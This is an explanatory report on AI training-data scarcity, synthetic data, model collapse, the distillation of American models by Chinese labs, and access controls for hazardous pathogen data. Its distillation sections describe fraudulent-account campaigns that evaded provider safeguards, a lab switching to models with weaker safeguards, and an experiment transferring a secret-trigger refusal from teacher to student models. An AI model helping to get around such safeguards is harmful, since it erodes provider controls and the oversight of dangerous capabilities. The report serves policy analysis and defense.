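Uneven repetition can be worse. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* describes models that got a tenth of their training tokens from repeated documents. In the most damaging case, the largest model did only as well as one trained without repetition using about two thirds of the compute. Web archives contain many copied pages, so developers have to remove duplicates before they decide what to repeat on purpose.

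Developers with plenty of compute can do better than only repeating the same data. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. They first strengthened weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight slightly toward zero during training, which makes it harder for the model to memorize quirks of the text. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Extrapolating to unlimited size, they estimated that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the two methods combined. Averaging eight models takes a lot of computation to run, but they could train a single small model to imitate the average and keep 83% of the benefit from averaging.

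The same approach worked when an existing model was trained further on mathematics. With 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, it beat the standard method with 73 billion. Xu and colleagues got a smaller gain by hiding random words in the training text. They estimated that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data.

It isn't clear how much of this will carry over to the largest models. A dataset of 200 million tokens is 50,000 times smaller than one of 10 trillion. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also points out that the best possible result can require an impractical number of training steps, and each step has to wait for the one before, so a developer with more chips can't always finish sooner. Scarce text may therefore delay a model somewhat even where compute can make up for the shortage.

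### Text that models write

Synthetic data can supply new text without anyone writing it. The most common way to produce it for pretraining is to have a model rephrase existing text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), researchers had a model rewrite ordinary web documents as English Wikipedia articles. It rewrote each document several times, with some randomness so that the versions differed. The average document shrank from 1,243 tokens to 708. The researchers then trained a new model on a mix of the originals and the rewritten articles. Rephrasing adds few facts, but the new model is trained on the same facts in different words, which probably makes it harder for it to rely on memorizing one sentence. A developer may object if a competitor uses its model for the rewriting.

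Developers now generate synthetic training data on a very large scale. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens while preparing data for the US developer Arcee, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Arcee's largest model trained on 17 trillion tokens in total. The 10 trillion synthetic tokens described in *K2-Horizon* include long worked solutions to problems, which make up nearly 17% of the training data. The developers didn't check most of these solutions against correct answers. They were more concerned about variety, because a model that writes trillions of tokens tends to repeat a few patterns, and strict checking would have removed much of the variety.

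Experiments generally favor mixing synthetic and human text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested ten proportions of synthetic text, from none to all, and found that a mix of about 30% rephrased text and 70% ordinary web text gave the lowest loss. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share of synthetic text was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. But 25% was the largest share tested at that size, so the optimum may be higher.

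Some small models do well without training directly on human text. *It's All Training* (2026) presents models trained only on synthetic text generated from open sources such as Wikipedia. On a test of the factual accuracy of a model's writing, they beat other models of their size while using 10 to 140 times fewer tokens. But they knew less about topics outside those sources. When asked about people and things the sources didn't cover, one model declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web pages. Declining is better than making up an answer, but the model still lacked the knowledge. By generating synthetic text, the researchers made much better use of Wikipedia, but they didn't replace the rest of the web.

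*K2-Horizon* reports a related pattern, in which mathematical and instructional data helped small models quickly and then stopped helping, while web text became more valuable as the models grew. If this holds more widely, a shortage of human text would most hurt the companies with the largest models.

### Whether models trained on model output collapse

Data scarcity would still slow AI development if synthetic text gradually ruined the models trained on it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that it can. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a similar dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that output, and repeated the process for several generations. Later models produced increasingly repetitive and confused text.

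When models train on text written by earlier models, they inherit those models' mistakes, but much of the damage comes from losing rare material. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and that each model writes 1,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 37% (0.999^1000). If none does, neither the next model nor any later one can learn about it. The same thing happens to unusual words, minority opinions and odd cases, until only the most typical text is left.

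Shumailov and colleagues saw this most clearly when they discarded the original text at every generation. When they kept a random 10% of it in each round, the decline was minor. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) trained each model on all the original data plus the output of all earlier models. Their small language models, trained on children's stories, got worse when generated text replaced the earlier text, but not when it was added to the earlier text.

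They explained the difference with a simple statistical model, in which someone repeatedly fits a line to data that the previous line helped to generate. If each dataset replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten generations as after one. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds 1.65 times its size after the first generation, however many generations follow.

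Adding to the data means that the tenth generation has ten times as much to train on as the first. A developer that couldn't train on all of it would have to take a sample, and only a tenth of an even sample would be original. The result also shows only that the error stays within a bound, not that synthetic data makes a model better.

Neither experiment looks much like what developers do now. In the Arcee project, for example, most of the synthetic web text was rewritten human documents, and developers usually filter the output and mix in other human text. That is far from training a model on its own unedited output for many generations. The danger is greater for new crawls of the web, where machine-written pages are hard to recognize, but established developers have some protection because they still have their older crawls. Model collapse is a good reason to keep old human text, but it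 seems unlikely to stop developers that have kept it.

### When a machine can check the answer

Synthetic data is most useful where a program can check whether an answer is right, as with programming exercises that come with tests. A developer can train a model on the model's own correct solutions, use the improved model on harder problems, and repeat this for as long as the developer has enough problems and chips.

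Most of the cost of such data is computing. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to generate a token and about 6N to train on one. Suppose each attempt at a problem takes 2,000 tokens and 5% of attempts succeed. On average, the model writes 40,000 tokens for each good solution. This takes 80,000N operations, nearly seven times the 12,000N needed to train on the solution. If the model improves until half its attempts succeed, a good solution takes only 8,000N operations to generate. But a model that never succeeds produces no good solutions to train on, however much computing it uses.

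A small amount of human data can be used to generate much more. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, started from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers and led to trillions of generated tokens. That is roughly 100,000 generated tokens for each human one. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI's models were writing about 100 billion tokens a day for users in early 2024. At that rate, a company could generate more than 36 trillion tokens a year, about three and a half times the size of the largest training datasets at the time.

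In self-play, a model can even supply its own problems. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its developers gave it no human games, only the rules, which were enough to determine who had won. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) tried something similar with language models. One model wrote and solved programming puzzles, and a computer ran the code to check the answers. The model received the most reward for writing puzzles that it could solve only occasionally, so the puzzles tended to get harder as it improved. But unlike AlphaZero, it had already been pretrained on an enormous amount of human text.

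Researchers still disagree about how much a model can learn in this way. Epoch AI mentions early evidence that a model may mainly get better at finding answers it could already produce occasionally. AlphaZero's success suggests that this isn't a general limit, at least where the rules are exact and the model can practice indefinitely. Many valuable tasks lack exact rules. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a legal argument would persuade a judge, which is part of why developers still commission work from experts.

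For tasks that a machine can check, limiting human text would mostly make developers spend more on compute. Someone still has to write the first problems and build reliable tests, but a developer with many chips can turn a small collection of problems into a very large one. Controlling chips would therefore be a better way to slow progress in mathematics or programming. A shift away from human text could also weaken existing rules. Caputo points out that the main laws on advanced AI took pretraining scale as their guide to which models are dangerous. If a shortage of text pushes developers toward other methods, a model may gain dangerous abilities without a pretraining run large enough to attract attention. The European Union's threshold counts all the compute used to train a model, but Caputo doubts that the wording clearly covers these newer sources of ability.

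### Data that someone still has to collect

More compute can't supply observations that nobody has made. Epoch AI argues that specialist data will remain essential where a model can't learn the subject from other data and collecting the data takes special skills or equipment, and gives the structure of biological molecules as an example. AlphaFold could learn to predict the shapes of proteins because laboratories had already measured many of them. A model that predicts how other kinds of molecules behave will need similar databases, many of which laboratories have yet to build. Some measurements of pathogens are also specialist data of this kind.

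Simulation helps where scientists know the governing equations and have the computing power to solve them, but much less where the equations leave out something important, as they often do for a new drug's effects on patients. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas likewise accept that companies can partly replace data with compute, but not in new fields or for rare situations that existing data doesn't cover. A driving program could generate a million variations on a known kind of accident and still miss a kind that its designers never thought of.

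Some languages are short of data too. Muennighoff and colleagues note that a large filtered web collection contains only about 100 million tokens in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. A developer can translate English text into Basque, but the translation will contain little about life in the Basque Country that isn't already written in English.

Images and video are far more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images were equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its video to about 1,350 trillion. Epoch AI thinks such material could increase the public stock tenfold or more, though training on more video might not make a model much better at, say, writing software.

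The data that would fill these gaps is easier to control than general text. A company that lacks a million measurements of how molecules bind has to pay a laboratory to make them, get them from someone who already has them, or do without. Buying more chips won't produce them, and if only three laboratories own the necessary instruments, a regulator only has to monitor those three.

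## Copying a model's abilities by training on its outputs

A company that can't get a laboratory's measurements may still get some of their value from a model trained on them. It can ask that model questions, save the answers and train its own model on them. This is distillation. Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model trained on its answers the student.

### How distillation works

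Suppose a developer wants a small student model to solve arithmetic word problems. It collects problems, such as how far Jack drives in nine years if he covers 37,000 miles every four months. It sends each one to the teacher, which writes out the steps and the answer (111,000 miles a year, so 999,000 in nine years). The developer throws out bad responses and fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining ones token by token. *Compress-Distill* (2026), for example, trained students to predict the response but not the question.

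A model's written steps, or reasoning trace, can teach another model far more than its final answers do. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training on questions and final answers raised its score from 0.76% to 3.43%, while training on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models raised it to between 52% and 55%. Training on answers alone would also have taught the model the answer format, so most of the gain probably came from the steps. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the same kind of training brought only small gains.

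Distillation doesn't require a huge number of examples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes one project, Bespoke-Stratos, that fine-tuned models on 16,700 responses from DeepSeek R1. OpenThoughts, a project outside DeepSeek, used a million examples to train a model with 32 billion parameters. On tests of competition mathematics and programming, that model matched one of the same size that DeepSeek itself had distilled from R1.

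### How one developer's data helps another

Distillation weakens controls on the original data because the student model's developer never needs to hold that data. For example, Wiley licensed its scientific texts to Anthropic. A developer that has never dealt with Wiley could ask Claude, Anthropic's family of models, thousands of chemistry questions and train its own model on the answers. That model might learn some of what Claude had learned from Wiley's texts, even though the developer never obtained them.

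The student can benefit even when the questions put to the teacher are unrelated to the restricted data. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher on the training questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test. The teacher then answered everyday requests from an unrelated dataset, and a smaller student model trained only on those answers. The student's score on science questions that neither model had trained on rose from 50.0% to 57.3%. With a teacher that hadn't been fine-tuned on the science questions, the score was 49.2%, so the difference seems to come from data that the student never saw. Students improved almost as much when the teacher output only sequences of numbers.

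The same experiment suggests that much of the teacher's benefit doesn't reach the student. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, one teacher scored 64.7% after training on a set that included the test questions. Its student's score rose from 29.3% to 35.9%, closing less than a fifth of the gap. Some of the other GPQA gains are about ten questions out of 198, so chance may account for part of them. The students also came from the same model families as their teachers. Mansurov and colleagues note that in earlier work, traits passed between models through number sequences only when both had started from the same base model. A company distilling a competitor's model would probably need to ask that model about the subject it cares about.

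Even so, a regulator who searched the student's training files for the restricted material would find nothing. A license or access rule for the original files does not restrict this kind of copying unless it also covers the outputs of models trained on them.

### The dispute over American models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Their requests mainly involved reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

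The numbers had grown a great deal by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It gives these counts for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
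| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The periods differ, so the table doesn't show who did the most per day. Anthropic made the attributions itself, largely from account and traffic records that outsiders can't inspect.

The same month, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). They accused the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of using distillation to extract billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

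Some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, while OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. At most, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed to later updates.

Chinese officials have defended distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report from November, describes a meeting in Chengdu in July at which US officials warned that some of the conduct might be intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side called distillation a standard method of AI development. It was open to acting against actual theft, according to a US official, but made no concrete commitments. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI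 Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce has called the US accusations "groundless and legally unsound". Anthropic and the US agencies also accept that distillation is legitimate in itself, and American labs routinely distill their own models into cheaper ones. The US complaint is about covertly distilling somebody else's model.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan similarly told a House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs have published innovations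 of their own.

The published counts can't settle how much distillation contributes. The US agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that it is central, but scale mainly shows that the companies found it worth the trouble. Measuring its contribution would require training the same model with and without the American outputs and comparing the results. A few good examples can also improve a model more than many poor ones. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in Chinese and English, according to AsiaOne, and used them to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model.

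Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret the figures. It supports US controls on chip exports, and argues that people who don't know about distillation would wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that those controls had failed. It adds that distilling at scale requires advanced chips. Reuters, by contrast, concludes that distillation could undercut the controls. The two claims are compatible, because distillation can make each chip more productive without removing the need for chips.

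A government may care about distillation even if it explains little of the overall gap. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes another Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defense systems. A control meant to deny AI capabilities to one actor could therefore fail even while American models stayed well ahead.

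### What the law and the terms of service allow

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and contracts impose the main restrictions on it. OpenAI's terms bar customers, with some exceptions, from using its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms do the same unless Anthropic gives permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to Fortune (2026), US export controls didn't cover unauthorized distillation at scale as of June 2026. Opening accounts with false identities or stolen payment cards, as Anthropic alleges some resellers did, may well be a crime whatever the customer does with the outputs.

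A contract generally binds only those who agree to it, but a model's outputs are easy to copy and pass to people who haven't agreed. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those records are nonrival, so a vendor can sell the same set to ten developers who have never had an account with Anthropic. Anthropic can't recall the copies, even if it closes the account that produced the conversations.

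### What a provider can do

A company that runs its model on its own servers decides who may use it and what they receive. It can check customers' identities and limit each customer's use, but limits on single accounts achieve little against a developer with thousands of accounts. In the February figures, accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which many honest customers might exceed. Providers therefore also look for patterns across accounts, and Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

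Providers can also hide the reasoning trace or show only a summary. This removes some of the most useful training material, but Allouah and colleagues found that student models could still learn a good deal from summaries. Providers also have to keep the final answer useful, because customers are paying for it.

Anthropic has tightened several of these measures. According to EconoTimes, the company said in October that early results showed distillers getting 90% to 99% less data, while classifiers blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had been cut by that much, between 1.5 million and 15 million would have remained. Even the lower number exceeds the million examples OpenThoughts used, although exchanges without full reasoning would be less useful. The measures would raise a distiller's costs and probably slow it down, but the experiments give little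 reason to expect them to stop distillation.

Some researchers have tried to make outputs less useful for training while keeping them useful to customers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests a method that alters the teacher's reasoning after the teacher has written it. Students trained on the altered traces did worse, even those that were already fairly capable. Allouah and colleagues are more doubtful, noting that researchers usually test such defenses on a student that treats every example alike. When they let the student adapt to the defense, its accuracy was roughly 50% higher than the usual test suggested. They also found that rewriting can noticeably lower the quality of the traces. Their own defense doesn't stop distillation either, and it makes the teacher take about 1.6 times as long to write a response, compared with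 2.9 times for the leading alternative.

Altering answers can also harm honest users. The US agencies advise companies to change responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so a customer flagged by mistake might get worse answers without knowing. Anthropic had this problem with a related safeguard, which silently limited Claude Fable's help with developing advanced AI models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic made the safeguard visible and apologized after an outcry. A passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says that when Anthropic has suspected distillation, it has instead had a weaker model answer and told the user.

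A provider can also mark its outputs, for example by favoring certain words in a pattern that a computer can detect. If a competitor's model later shows the same pattern, the provider has some evidence that the model was trained on those outputs. That evidence could help the provider enforce a contract or claim payment, but it would do little about a dangerous ability, because by then the competitor already has the model.

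### What a student can't get from its teacher

A teacher model can't pass on an ability it lacks, such as designing a pathogen. The student model may still surpass its teacher by training on other data or practicing on problems with checkable answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying heavily on distillation leaves developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

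A developer can also withhold an ability that its model has. The surest way is to keep the model from the public. Anthropic reported no attempts to distill Mythos 5, which only approved users could access. For a public model, one provider's refusal is of limited use if a competitor's model will answer the same questions. Anthropic reported that Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable, a public model with strong safeguards in that area, and eventually gave up. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker.

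Withholding a model's outputs protects specific knowledge better than general skill. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. A distilled model that learns to reason better can apply that skill to chemistry from its other training data. But it may not learn to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards don't transfer to models distilled from it.

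Mansurov and colleagues showed that a behavior can fail to transfer from teacher models to student models. They trained teachers to refuse any request containing a secret trigger, and the teachers refused at least 99% of these requests. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary text refused at most 3%, presumably because the text gave them too few examples to learn from.

### After the weights are public

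Access to a model is excludable, though imperfectly, while its owner serves it over a network. Once the owner publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines, where the owner can't close accounts or notice unusual traffic. The US agencies' list of models that Moonshot used includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released.

Publishing the weights also lets anyone who has them read the exact probability that the model gives to every possible next token, as well as the text it produces. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, student models that learned to match these probabilities on everyday requests picked up much more of the hidden behavior. They refused between 19% and 85.5% of requests with the trigger.

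A single distiller can therefore end the exclusion for everyone by publishing its student model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese labs publish their weights, and that Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on the sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5 and its two successors. *Compress-Distill* used Qwen 3.5 models as both teacher and students. If Anthropic is right, its account checks cannot stop others from copying whatever those models learned from Claude.

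## Restricting access to hazardous datasets

If a hazardous dataset never reaches a developer, no model trained on it will exist for others to distill, so a government might do better to restrict the data itself. This would be hopeless for general web text but looks more promising for narrow data that is expensive to produce and that only a few laboratories hold.

The leading example of hazardous data is measurements of dangerous viruses. A laboratory can make thousands of versions of a viral protein and test how well each one works, producing a table that links genetic changes to their effects. Scientists call this functional data. Vaccine designers can use it to anticipate which variants will escape immunity, but a model trained on enough of it might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Many people can now get the computers and code to train a biology model, but producing the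 measurements takes money and expertise. For this reason, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that data may be among the best places to intervene.

### Five levels of pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much each kind is likely to help a model predict or design dangerous viruses. The name is modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated.

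| Level | Kind of data, in general terms | Condition of access | Examples of added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Logs of who took what, limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Measurements of traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks in the data |
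| BDL-3 | Measurements of traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the particular use | Work inside a secure environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, a record of where the data came from |

Each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it. A decoy record might describe a protein that could never fold properly. Legitimate researchers would have little reason to open it, so the provider can treat any access as a warning.

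Some of these tools aren't ready. To notice suspicious downloads, a provider has to know what normal use looks like, and Bloomfield and colleagues say that good baselines are lacking. Confidential computing uses special hardware to hide data even from the people who run the machines. But keeping data hidden throughout a research project is an unsolved problem, and Bloomfield and colleagues suspect it may be impossible.

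Bloomfield and colleagues also want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules for which virus families, kinds of measurement and quantities of data belong at each level. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist would classify the project, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body.

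These rules would bind private companies as well as universities, whereas many US research-safety rules cover only recipients of government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues also want a neutral body to enforce the rules, because they doubt that funders and scientists can judge the risks of their own work objectively. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has run many earlier oversight schemes and is also the world's largest funder of basic research.

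Clear rules may be the hardest part to deliver. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize existing US policy as vague because it asks scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. Yet they define their own levels by what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system. They leave the board to turn these definitions into objective tests, and until it does, two committees could easily put the same experiment at different levels.

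### Using data without holding it

BDL-3 and BDL-4 depend on trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where approved people can analyze data without taking it away. England's OpenSAFELY already works this way for electronic health records. A scientist gets approval for a project, signs an agreement and sends in a program, which runs on isolated machines next to the data. A reviewer checks any output before it leaves and may release a summary or a chart but hold back individual records. For virus data, the reviewer would also look for dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions.

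Twenty teams can run programs on a dataset in a secure environment at the same time, and the data stays excludable because none of them receives a copy. In the invented example where 20 organizations each held a copy and had a 1% yearly chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak over five years was about 63%. Suppose instead that the 20 organizations work inside one secure environment, which holds the only copy and has a 1% yearly chance of leaking it. Each organization also has a 1% yearly chance of trying to smuggle the data out, and output checks stop nine attempts in ten. The five-year chance of a leak falls to about 14%. Without the output checks, it would be about 65%, no better than if each organization had a copy.

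Checking is harder when the output is an AI model, because a model can memorize some of its training data and its weights encode much of what can be learned from the data. Bloomfield and colleagues propose barring teams from exporting the raw weights of models trained on high-hazard data. A team could still use such a model inside the environment or let outsiders send it questions. But outsiders who ask enough questions may be able to distill it by training another model on its answers, so access to the model would need limits too. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello of the biosecurity group NTI|bio propose tiers of access to biological AI tools, with stricter checks on users as a tool's risk rises.

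Existing environments have mostly served statistical research, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown these environments can support large AI training runs. Such runs would need secure clusters of AI chips, which few small laboratories could afford. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Congress pay to build a shared platform, with user fees covering part of its running costs.

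### What a model can learn from open data

The levels are based on the assumption that a model's abilities stay close to the content of its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues expect functional data to matter most because cells and organisms are so complicated that a genome alone reveals little about how easily a virus will spread. The evidence so far comes mainly from sequence and structure data. When developers left viral data out of two leading biology models, the models did worse on viral tasks.

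Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict viral fitness, roughly how well a virus reproduces, from sequences alone. This is possible because sequences carry a record of evolution. A change that almost never appears among thousands of related viruses probably harms them. If models learn enough this way, restricting functional data would achieve little, and the researchers accept that they would then have to revise the levels. They describe the levels as hypotheses and call for experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure the effect on a model's abilities.

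Models may also learn about viruses from non-viral data. In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 66 models trained on genetic sequences. One of them, AIDO.DNA-7B, had no viral sequences in its training data but still did well at sorting viruses into families and broader groups. On viruses from genera missing from the examples, it scored 69.9 out of 100, compared with 75.9 for LucaVirus, a model trained on a wide range of viruses. Ye and colleagues suggest that AIDO.DNA-7B learned from remnants of old viral infections that survive in the genomes of host species. If so, removing every viral file from a training set would still leave some viral information in it.

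This is weaker evidence against the levels than it first appears. Ye and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of each model using labeled viral sequences, so AIDO.DNA-7B did get help from viral data. A simple neural network with no pretraining scored 66.1 on the same task. On predicting what kind of host a virus infects, the simple network beat AIDO.DNA-7B by 84.4 to 80.7.

Recognizing a virus's family also takes much less than knowing how to make it spread faster. Ye and colleagues had models complete viral genes from their opening stretch. Of the 1,143 resulting proteins they compared with natural counterparts, only 22 had broadly the same predicted shape. So functional data probably still gives a model something it can't easily get elsewhere. How long that will last is uncertain, especially as scientists connect biology models to general-purpose AI agents, a trend that *Biological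 data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes.

### Published data and new data

The Pathogen Data Board would oversee only newly created data and leave published data public, because no rule can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that one developer excluded viral data from its model's training, but researchers have already undone this by training the model further on data from viruses that infect people.

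This limit affects BDL-1 most, because one more sequence from a well-known virus family adds little to what is already public. Ye and colleagues built their test from 58,314 viral sequences in public databases and then released the collection. They also trained a very small model, with 436,000 parameters, on a mix of human, viral and other sequences. Its average classification score was 39.3, compared with 23.5 for the much larger model it was based on. The viral part of the mix started from only 12,000 training sequences from an existing collection, so a developer doesn't need future sequences to train a model to recognize viruses.

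Restrictions on new data are more likely to work at the higher levels, because each dataset there requires its own experiments, and measurements from an old strain may not apply well to a new one. But this advantage will shrink if the experiments become cheap, and Bloomfield and colleagues observe that methods for collecting pathogen data in bulk are advancing rapidly.

A laboratory in a country without such rules could also publish equivalent measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme can work in the long run only if all countries with significant biological research adopt something similar. They are optimistic, since no country gains from the spread of these abilities. Until then, a national rule might delay the publication of some datasets, particularly those that only a few laboratories could produce.

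### Secrecy rules that already exist

NIH already controls access to the genomes of individual people. Researchers must get approval for a project and name everyone who will use the data, and they may not share the data with anyone else. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) extends these limits to AI by treating a generative model trained on controlled genomes, including its weights, as a derivative of the data. Approved users may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved, and they may not keep it after the project closes.

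A rule that covered only the original files would let a researcher delete the genomes and publish a model that had memorized some of them. NIH's rule prohibits this, but it can also force a laboratory to discard a useful model. NIH presented the rule as an interim measure, and in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) it asked researchers how they could share such models without leaking the data. Enforcement is another concern. NIH's draft policy on controlled data (2025) cites a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, that NIH proactively monitor researchers' compliance.

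Shared virus databases are much more open. GISAID, where laboratories share influenza and coronavirus sequences, asks users to identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and not pass the sequences to outsiders. Its founders mainly wanted to encourage sharing by protecting contributors' credit. These terms help identify who has the data and may deter careless copying, but they won't stop someone willing to register and lie. BDL-1 would work similarly. Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the BDL proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post the data for anonymous download.

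The strictest precedent is the secrecy around nuclear weapons design. Under US law, this information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. The BDL proposal likewise covers new data from private laboratories. Nuclear secrecy didn't last against a determined state, however. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the US wartime bomb project, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949. Historians often estimate that spying saved them a year or two.

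Secrecy also failed to stop people from working out the design. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in under three years. Similarly, a capable model might reconstruct the contents of a restricted pathogen dataset from open sources. Governments had a second barrier against nuclear weapons because plutonium and enriched uranium are rival and very hard to make. Someone who obtains pathogen data still needs materials and laboratory skill, but those are much easier to get than plutonium.

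### The leak at UK Biobank

UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers, had moved most of its research into a secure environment before the leak in April 2026. That month an anonymous researcher warned the organization that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff then found two more listings.

In June, UK Biobank (2026) published an investigation into how the data got out. In two of the three cases, someone who wasn't registered on an approved project had used a registered researcher's account. The platform blocked downloads of the original files, but researchers could export their results, and nobody checked whether the results contained records of individual people. UK Biobank believes the people responsible modified the data and exported it as results. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank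 believes nobody bought anything from them, though its independent risk expert noted that some of the information was hard to verify.

The lack of output checks was already known. In 2025, UK Biobank, the government and England's health service had agreed to keep family doctors' records off the platform until the checks were in place. An automated checking system was due in early 2027, but the rest of the data was already on the platform.

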